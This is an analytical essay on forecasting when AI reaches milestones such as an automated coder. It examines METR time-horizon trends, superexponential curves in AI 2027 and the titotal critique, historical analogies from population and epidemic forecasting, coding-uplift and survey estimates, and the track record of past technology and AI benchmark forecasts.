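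Later AI models have ruled out the simple S-curve. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. The leading horizons were around two hours at the fitted inflection point in June 2025, so the implied ceiling is about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the paper, has an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The low end of its interval, 5 hours, is also above the ceiling, although METR's newer task suite gives somewhat longer horizons than the one used for the fit. METR later estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

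The two-part model is harder to test. It stays close to METR's original seven-month trend until about 3 July 2026 and flattens afterwards. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, that trend gives only about 8 hours in July 2026, so the model and the trend were both too low before they were due to separate. This counts against the fitted dates but doesn't rule out a later plateau. METR also has difficulty measuring horizons above 16 hours, so its chart might not show a plateau that began this summer.

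The same difficulty makes it hard to tell whether progress has sped up. According to Lee, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier, but the measurement is so noisy that the jump may be a statistical artefact. Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Claude Mythos Preview was not far off trend on the ECI, which covers more kinds of task.

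### The case for superexponential growth

One argument for superexponential growth is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have an infinite time horizon, because it could do any task a person can do, however long the task takes. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if AGI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

The argument's weak point is the word "infinite", because METR measures how often an AI succeeds without comparing it to how often people do. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so an AI as reliable as a skilled person would still have a finite horizon. Even if the argument is right, we can't tell from it when the speed-up begins. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon is a century long, which would leave the date of the one-month horizon unchanged.

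A second argument is that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. Someone who can manage a year-long project has probably learned most of what a two-year project requires, while going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may demand new skills. The counterargument is that AI models learn from examples, and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects than of short ones.

Both arguments appear in the timelines forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The forecast, whose main authors included Eli Lifland, estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. One version extends METR's 80% horizon from 15 minutes, with a first doubling time of 4.5 months. It gives 40–45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes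 10% less time than the one before.

On that curve, with a first doubling time of T, the wait for n doublings is

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the wait approaches 10T. With T at 4.5 months, the horizon passes any threshold within 45 months. The table compares this with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. It counts a working year as about 2,000 hours.

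| Doublings | Horizon reached from 15 minutes | Wait at a constant rate | Wait if each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 130 working years | 90 months | 40 months |
| 40 | 140 million working years | 180 months | 44 months |

The two main forecasters disagreed about what horizon a superhuman coder would need. One chose 1.5 months and Lifland chose 10 years, about 80 times as long. If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, choosing the longer one delays the forecast by more than two years. On the accelerating curve, the delay is less than eight months, so assuming acceleration removes most of the effect of their disagreement.

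The time until the latest possible date is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling shortens. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, the limit would be 90 months, and at 15% it would be 30. The original model fixed this reduction at 10%, with no uncertainty.

### The dispute over the AI 2027 curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecast. Zvi responds point by point in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* and agrees with some of it. He explains that the model has two separate sources of superexponential growth, the assumption that doublings get easier and the speedup of AI research by AI. Every version of the forecast includes the second, so even the one labeled exponential accelerates.

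titotal's main objection was that neither the data nor the arguments favour this particular curve. To show this, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. On the first, every doubling took about 8% less time than the last. The second was a quadratic in the logarithm of the horizon. They fitted the past almost equally well, but the first reached infinity by 2030 and the second gave a horizon of a few months at that point. titotal also drew six curves, each with a plausible argument for ignoring some of the data, and got arrival dates for the superhuman coder that ranged from under a year away to never.

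A reader tested the model by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. This puts every goal about 36 doublings further away, but the model's median arrival date was still only 2035. On the accelerating curve alone, the change adds about 15 months to the wait for a 1.5-month horizon. Zvi accepts that this exposes a flaw, because the reasons for expecting acceleration make sense only once AI can do tasks that take at least a few minutes. He considers the flaw less serious for a forecast that starts from the real horizon.

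Lifland agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when it started from very short horizons, and that his choice of curve was fairly arbitrary. He conceded that a graph the group had shared didn't represent the model's typical output, dropped one of the arguments for acceleration, and awarded titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He had already prepared a revised model, which treated the 10% as uncertain and let the acceleration begin later in some simulations. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030 for a superhuman coder, with a 25–40% chance of one by the end of 2027. The group has since replaced it with the AI Futures Model.

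He disagreed that forecasters should leave out whatever they can't estimate from data. He argued that every AGI forecast needs intuitive estimates, and that leaving out a possible acceleration amounts to estimating it at zero. He also thought the case that doublings get easier was much stronger at long horizons, since going from 100 years to 1,000 is probably easier than going from one day to ten. Even for a reader confident that doublings don't get easier, he put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 above 10%.

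Lifland is right that a constant doubling time is also an assumption. But titotal's two fits show that the precise date depends mostly on which accelerating curve the forecaster picks, and METR's data are little help in choosing one. The model is better evidence that an early date is possible than it is for any particular year.

### A population forecast that reached infinity in November 2026

The accelerating curve in *AI 2027* has a precedent in demography. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*:

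N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

They fitted it to 24 estimates of population from the time of Christ to 1958 and got k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026. On that date the formula divides by zero, so the predicted population is infinite. They gave the date an error of 5.5 years.

The *AI 2027* curve can be written in the same form, with a k of about 6.6. On both curves, each doubling takes a fixed share of the remaining time, about half for von Foerster's population and a tenth for the AI time horizon.

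The population formula matched two thousand years of data to within about 7%, and it had a mechanism, since people who can communicate and cooperate may overcome limits that hold back other species. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. It also kept working after publication. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway to the predicted date, the population was still slightly ahead of the formula.

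*End of the world in 2026?* shows that the population fell below the curve around 2000. For 2016, the formula gave about 17 billion people, but the real number was about 7.5 billion. The predicted date passed three weeks ago, when a little over 8 billion people were alive.

The growth rate had diverged from the formula before the total did. In 1994 the total still matched, but the formula implied growth of 3% a year and the actual rate was about half that. A forecaster who checks only whether new points fall near the curve can therefore miss a change that has been under way for decades. The equivalent check for AI is whether recent doublings are taking longer, which is hard to tell when each model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

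Refitting doesn't solve the problem either. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 also fits the data reasonably well. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko used data up to 2023 and found that the growth phase that began around 1700 extrapolates to infinity in 2030.

### Why nobody could date the peak of an epidemic

Epidemics are a useful comparison for S-curves because their growth is certain to end and scientists understand why. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) asked whether anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave while cases were still rising. They used a standard epidemic model, in which people move from susceptible to infected to recovered or dead, and added a group for susceptible people confined at home.

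With data up to 29 March 2020, two weeks into Spain's lockdown, the model fitted past cases well, but its 95% range for future cases included both a curve that flattened and one that kept growing exponentially. The model gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would bring cases to a peak and a 74% chance that it would only slow their growth. Cases peaked around 18 April. But Spain had closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, after the forecast's data ended, so the peak doesn't show that 26% was too low.

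The curve of cases was already bending downwards in March, but Castro and colleagues show that this did not prove a peak was coming. A lockdown bends the curve even if it is too weak to stop the epidemic. In that case, growth slows for a while and then settles into a second exponential with a longer doubling time. During the bend, this can look the same as an epidemic heading for its peak.

The forecasts would have been uncertain even with better data. The researchers simulated an epidemic that the lockdown failed to stop, and generated case numbers from it with no errors or gaps. When they fitted the model to the growing phase, the range of possible futures was still wide, and in 3% of them the epidemic came under control. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. Even after the real epidemic had peaked, the estimated date on which confirmed cases would fall below 1,000 was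 uncertain by about three months.

Nobody knows whether AI time horizons have a ceiling or how high it would be, whereas epidemiologists know that an outbreak must end when it runs out of people to infect. If the horizon's growth slows next year, that could be the start of a plateau or a change to a slower exponential, and the first few models after the change probably won't be enough to tell which.

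### Evidence about causes

Knowledge from outside the curve can help predict when it will bend. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* studied Brazil's Zika outbreaks of 2015 and 2016 and found that estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data went slightly past the turning point. But mosquitoes spread Zika, and their numbers fall sharply from May each year, so a forecaster could expect the turning point before then. Fixing the turning point near its true date made the estimates much more accurate.

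For AI, the equivalent is to look for whatever might speed up or hold back progress. METR did some of this in its investigation at Anthropic, which found capabilities improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, and that METR was confident faster growth in computing power was not the cause. This supports the feedback loop in the superexponential case, in which better AI speeds up AI research. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and said its view had changed several times during the investigation.

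Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions cover the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't easily check that conclusion. He adds that the public models alone could also fit a single jump in capability with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at the old rate. Only the unreleased models make that reading hard to sustain. According to Infobae, an estimate Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model put the speed-up at 1.7 times, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included newer unreleased models.

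Naam, by contrast, presents evidence that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's internal research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This doesn't contradict the faster growth METR measured at Anthropic, because the record covers only four months and OpenAI's work is messier than METR's well-defined tasks. But it does mean that a forecaster could be right about an accelerating curve on benchmarks and still predict too early a date for the same ability in ordinary work.

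## How does the definition of the milestone change the date?

Two forecasters who extend the same curve will give different dates if they disagree about which value counts as the milestone. The examples so far have used a time horizon of one working month, but nobody has shown that an AI with that horizon could replace a software engineer. At four months per doubling, raising the threshold tenfold delays the milestone by 13 months, the same as correcting a tenfold overestimate of the current level.

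### How reliable does the AI have to be?

An AI with a one-month 50% horizon still fails half of its month-long tasks, and requiring a higher success rate delays the milestone. Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, but its 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If both horizons double every four months from the model's release in April 2026, the 50% horizon reaches one month by May 2027 and the 80% horizon does so in March 2028.

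Some work needs much higher reliability. METR's Thomas Kwa writes that when mistakes are serious or hard to spot, a task may be worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. We can roughly estimate the resulting delay from METR's logistic curve. On the curve's log-odds scale, 98% is 2.8 times as far from 50% as 80% is. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the 98% horizon is therefore about 1/90 of the 50% horizon (5 to the power 2.8 is about 90). Closing that gap takes about 6.5 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the 98% horizon would reach a given task length about 26 months after the 50% horizon does.

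This calculation relies on a part of METR's fitted curve where there is almost no data, so a milestone that requires 99% reliability has no measured trend to extend. METR fits only two numbers for each model, so even the 80% horizon isn't a separate measurement, and a model that does better on very long tasks can end up with a lower one. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

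The date also depends on the kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. If both horizons double every four months, screen-based work reaches the same threshold 21 to 27 months after software work.

### Which time horizon makes an automated coder?

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the automated coder as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Human engineers could still be useful at that point, because the definition only requires the AI to be worth more to the company than they are.

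This definition doesn't mention a time horizon, so forecasters have to guess which one it corresponds to. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. His colleague Lifland used a horizon of 125 years. A physicist commenting on the group's blog argued for ten years, because an engineer spends roughly that much time on engineering in a whole career, though he or she thought even one month might be enough.

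The table shows when the 80% horizon reaches each of these thresholds, starting from Claude Mythos Preview and counting a working year as 2,000 hours. The last column uses the 204-day doubling time from METR's original paper.

| Threshold at 80% success | Doublings needed | Date at 4 months per doubling | Date at 204 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 5.8 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
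| 10 years | 12.7 | June 2030 | May 2033 |
| 125 years | 16.3 | September 2031 | May 2035 |

The choice of threshold also depends on the choice of curve. Kokotajlo thinks a horizon of X naturally means that a company should hire a person for coding tasks much longer than X and use the AI for much shorter ones. On that reading, the infinite-horizon argument for superexponential growth applies, so a forecaster who prefers an exponential needs a finite threshold and a different interpretation of the horizon. One of the model's authors agreed that combining an exponential with one such threshold, the physicist's ten years, was reasonable.

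### How the AI Futures Model turns a threshold into a date

The AI Futures Model extends the horizon over effective compute instead of over calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so it grows when a company buys more chips or finds better algorithms. The model works in four steps:

1. It projects the leading company's chips and staff, and from these its effective compute.
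2. It extends the time horizon trend to the chosen threshold, which gives the effective compute an automated coder needs.
3. It raises the share of coding tasks that AI can do as effective compute grows. This speeds up research, so effective compute grows faster.
4. It reads off the date when effective compute reaches the required amount.

One of the model's 33 parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon is than the last. Kwa pointed out that changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2050. When Kokotajlo switched to a pure exponential and kept his other settings, his date moved five years later, to 2034, or only to 2030 if he also used the recent four-month doubling time. He wasn't sure he should keep the same threshold with a different curve.

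The AI Futures Project added two other measures to its model in August 2026, citing the unclear threshold and the disputed curve. The model can now estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder from the time horizon, coding uplift or AI companies' revenue. Each of the three authors combines the estimates using their own weights, and coding uplift gets the most weight.

### Coding uplift

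Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group extrapolates uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds. If this grows exponentially, the crossing-date formula applies with 1 subtracted from both values:

**wait = doubling time × log₂((threshold − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))**

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20x. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The full model's median threshold is 32x, which would take 25 months to reach. Kokotajlo uses a lower threshold because the full model leaves out the possibility of a company using AI for coding tasks that AI does less efficiently than people.

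The thresholds for uplift are much closer together than those for the time horizon. Going from 20x to 32x takes 0.7 doublings, whereas going from a one-month horizon to 125 years takes more than ten. But forecasters know the current time horizon better than the current uplift, as the next table shows with the doubling time fixed at five months.

| Current uplift | Wait for 20x | Wait for 32x |
|---|---|---|
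| 1.04x | 44 months | 48 months |
| 2x | 21 months | 25 months |
| 4x | 13 months | 17 months |

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. A METR study found a range of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The 4x figure is the average that Anthropic's employees reported in a 2026 survey.

The doubling time is uncertain too. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x about seven months later, which would mean a doubling time of two months. The group lengthens this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who had the impression that growth was slower. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, he would forecast a wait of 15 months instead of 21.

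These surveys are weak evidence for a growth rate. The 1.25x is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later survey. Subtracting 1 also magnifies errors in the early figure. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.1x, uplift minus 1 doubled 4.9 times by the second survey instead of 3.6. Developers can also be badly wrong about uplift. In an earlier METR trial, they thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down by about 20%.

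### Different kinds of uplift

Kwa (2026) shows why a forecaster has to check that the current value and the threshold refer to the same quantity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa asked how much more research this implied, assuming that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with code. In the simplest economic model, research output is

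output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

Eight times as much code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. Kwa also varied how easily extra code can substitute for other work.

| Can code replace other work? | Time now spent coding | Speed-up per hour of coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 17% | 23x | 2.8x |
| Moderately | 50% | 8x | 2.8x |
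| Easily | 95% | 4.2x | 3.1x |

When code is a poor replacement, researchers move their time to other work, so each remaining hour of coding must be extremely productive to explain the eightfold increase. The increase in research output is almost the same in every row, but the speed-up per hour of coding ranges from 4.2x to 23x. Someone who put 23x into the uplift formula would conclude that Kokotajlo's 20x threshold had already been passed, although he expects the automated coder to arrive in the future.

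Kwa's central estimate for research output is about 2.5x, because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The figure could be below 2x if AI writes much longer code to do the same job. He says this is his own view and that others at METR disagree.

Overall AI progress speeds up less than researchers do, because it also depends on computing power. Under one formula that Kwa cites, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make progress only 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires them to be 3.5 times as productive. This may be why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, even though its employees were reporting a 4x uplift.

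### Revenue, and whether the three methods are independent

For the revenue method, the AI Futures Project relates the leading AI company's run rate to the ECI and guesses the run rate when the automated coder arrives. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about a year of progress at the current pace. The AI Futures Project expects revenue growth to slow and uses a median of five to seven times a year. At that rate, raising the revenue threshold tenfold delays the date by 14 to 17 months. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it measures coding ability less directly than uplift does.

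All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. Kokotajlo found this striking and became somewhat more confident, because he had guessed the parameters without working out the dates they implied. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, though Lifland saw results from the simple uplift model before choosing his uplift values. It acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

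The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be. All three methods use the same projection of effective compute, so an unexpected shortage of chips would make all three dates too early. They also rely heavily on data from Anthropic, which supplied the uplift surveys and some of the revenue figures, and whose models have some of the longest measured horizons. Most importantly, each author chose the parameters for all three methods. One parameter can move the horizon method's date by more than 20 years, so the agreement may mainly show that each author's guesses are consistent with one another.

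METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is a somewhat better check, because Kwa's model has eight parameters and doesn't use a time horizon. Its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032. The model isn't fully independent either, since Kwa based it on the AI Futures Model and took many values from other forecasts.

The 99% matters a great deal to that date. In Kwa's model, the automated share f follows a logistic curve:

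f = σ(v × (log E − log E₅₀))

Here E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the work, and v sets how quickly automation spreads. Getting from 90% to 99% takes slightly more growth in log E than getting from 50% to 90%. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, as it does at the start of Kwa's model, the step from 90% to 99% would take between 1.4 and 3.9 years across his range for v. The time in the model differs because automation speeds up research and growth in computing power later slows. The share never reaches 100%, so the model gives no date for complete automation.

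### Why other experts say 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong forecasting records. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AGI, which it defined as a commercially available AI system that

- outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, and
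- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median is 2047. Including the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century lowers the experts' chance of AGI by 2050 to about 40% and moves their median to the late 2050s.

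Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 in the first-quarter update, about 22 years before the experts' 2050. Part of the gap arises because his date is for automating coding, while theirs is for automating every non-physical profession. The AI Futures Project's closest equivalent to the institute's AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In December 2025, Lifland put the automated coder in mid-2032 and gave a 60% chance that superintelligence, a still higher milestone, would follow within three years. By his estimates, the broader definition adds at most about three years, which puts his date for it around 2035. That is still about 15 years before the experts' date, and the gap is larger for Kokotajlo.

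Someone who expects AI to master coding soon but to struggle for decades with law or management would instead attribute most of the gap to the definition. The requirements on cost, commercial availability and majority agreement may also add some delay.

The survey also asked about a milestone with no such difference in definition. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster's date was 2028. Extending the trend from Claude Mythos Preview gives September 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, and January 2027 if it doubles every 204 days. The experts also expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours when the survey began to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is close to METR's long-run rate. Together, their two medians imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The gap between their date and the trend's therefore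 comes from different expectations about progress, and a better definition of the milestone wouldn't remove it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different dates. At the end of 2025, for example, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the same milestone were more than two years apart.

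The effect of a milestone's definition can be hard to separate from the effect of how a question is framed. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the technology. The AI Futures Project describes the later milestone as all occupations becoming fully automatable, which requires only that machines be able to do the work. On that reading, a machine that can do every task can also do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the framing of the questions. Sarma and colleagues report that wording can move answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

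A definition can also be too strict in some ways and too loose in others. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, criticises the AGI definition on Metaculus, a forecasting website. The definition requires robotics, which an AI wouldn't need for most remote jobs. But it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet it and still be unable to do those jobs.

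### What the date assumes about pauses

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has forecast when milestones would arrive if progress went as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether its earlier forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns such as government intervention. The supporting documents implied that they did, but some authors explicitly assumed there would be no such slowdowns. A reader who wants the actual date now has to add any delay from regulation, accidents or companies' own decisions.

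OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. If a pause stops progress completely and progress then resumes at the old rate, the milestone moves back by the length of the pause. The delay is shorter if research continues during the pause, or if a rival that didn't pause reaches the milestone first. A pause of a few weeks therefore matters much less than the uncertainty about current uplift, which moves the date by more than two years.

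A lasting slowdown has a larger effect because it lengthens every remaining doubling. If new safety requirements stretched Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time to seven and a half months, his 21-month wait would become 32 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask its panel to assume the fastest feasible progress, so its 2050 median can include any slowdowns the experts expect. This may explain some of the gap between 2050 and the AI Futures dates. Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down.

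Forecasts of the fastest feasible date are also harder to check. If the automated coder hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo could have been wrong about the technology, or AI companies could have moved more slowly than they could have. To tell which, someone would have to estimate how long the pauses and other restrictions had delayed it.

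## How accurate have dated forecasts been?

Enough forecasts have passed their target dates to compare them with what happened. The oldest date from the 1960s and cover technology in general, while most of the AI forecasts are from 2021 or later.

### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) compared past predictions with later events and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast affected its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Forecasts that relied on experts had the most predicted events that happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will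 happen and quantitative methods are best at predicting when.

They also found that events came earlier than forecast about as often as they came later. This is compatible with the long late tail calculated above, because counting misses doesn't measure their size. If half the events came a year early and the other half came ten years late, the count would still be even.

Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than forecasts about other technologies, and nothing in the data explained why. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a similar pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists later judged fewer than half of these forecasts to be good and timely. About 80% were correct in computers and communication,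 compared with at most 50% in any other field. Albright asks whether steady trends such as Moore's Law made computing easier to predict. But Kahn and Wiener allowed a window of 33 years, so a correct forecast on their list is little evidence of whether anyone could have predicted the right year.

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser concluded that we can learn little about accuracy from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many are too vague to grade. One from 1964 predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, and often nobody planned to check the results.

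The studies also lack a good baseline for comparison. A forecaster can get a high score by predicting only things that are almost certain, which could explain why the experts in Fye and colleagues' study did so well at predicting whether events would happen. That study did compare the forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser found the comparison unconvincing. He commissioned the same researchers to follow up with a study of more than 400 long-range forecasts, and found that hard to learn from too.

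### Forecasts of AI benchmark scores

Many AI forecasts since 2021 avoid some of these problems because they give a number, a date and a probability. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher whose group had helped create the MATH benchmark, launched a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Contestants predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be on 30 June in each of the next four years. The table shows the first year's results.

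| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (questions on specialised subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (recognising deliberately altered images) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were both outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt described the true scores as being in the far right tail of the predicted distributions. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The contestants expected it to reach 52% in June 2025, but it reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

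Steinhardt considered whether the contestants hadn't tried hard enough. The average payout was only about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution they could enter. But he had also paid a group of experienced forecasters, Samotsvety, who worked without that limit. They put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, so they too were surprised to see it four years earlier. Chance also had some effect, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed.

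Steinhardt had expected slower progress than the contestants did. In 2021 he thought their forecasts were consistent with a score of 80% by about 2028, which seemed wild to him. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% in September 2024.

Forecasts of benchmark scores were much more accurate in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. The next table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

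| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
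| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Some forecasters expected slow progress on Cybench because the tasks were hard, and did not extend the existing trend. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking tasks.

Epoch AI was most struck by how far forecasters underestimated the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even from there, the two- to threefold annual growth that many forecasters assumed gives at most $19 billion. Run rates actually grew 4.8-fold. If that growth was steady, the companies passed the forecast $16 billion in early August 2025, so a forecast that was too low by almost a factor of two was only about five months off in its date.

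Most of the respondents came through an AI newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this by 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later. Good one-year forecasts of benchmark scores therefore don't show whose AGI date to believe, because people can agree on next year's scores while disagreeing on how much those scores matter.

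Bold predictions by individuals have often been too early. *2025 in AI predictions* grades several, and rates Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, that year, but none did. Victor Taelin, a programmer, was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, but it did not.

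Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, instead predicted some events too late. In 2021 he published a scenario of the next five years of AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he correctly predicted that the US would restrict chip exports to China and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy. He expected the export restrictions in mid-2024 and the Diplomacy win in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. The reviewer co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge, but his examples fit Fye and colleagues' finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when.

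### Testing METR's 2025 trend

METR's trend can be tested in the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Going from 60 minutes to 12 hours takes 3.6 doublings, or 742 days at METR's 207-day doubling time, which puts a 12-hour horizon in March 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 reached it in February 2026, about 13 months early.

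METR published the 60-minute measurement in January 2026, before it corrected its curve-fitting method on 3 March. The old method included a penalty that made every success curve too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes after the correction. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. Even a 20% error in the 60-minute measurement would move the predicted date by only about two months.

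Other measurement errors matter more. The next table repeats the test with less favourable assumptions for the size of the miss.

| Assumption | Date on the trend | When the result came |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes to 12 hours, 207-day doubling time | March 2027 | 13 months early |
| Fast end of the doubling-time interval (166 days) | October 2026 | 8 months early |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on private tasks only (7 hours 11 minutes) | October 2026 | 8 months early |
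| Low end of Claude Opus 4.6's interval (5 hours) | June 2026 | over 4 months early |
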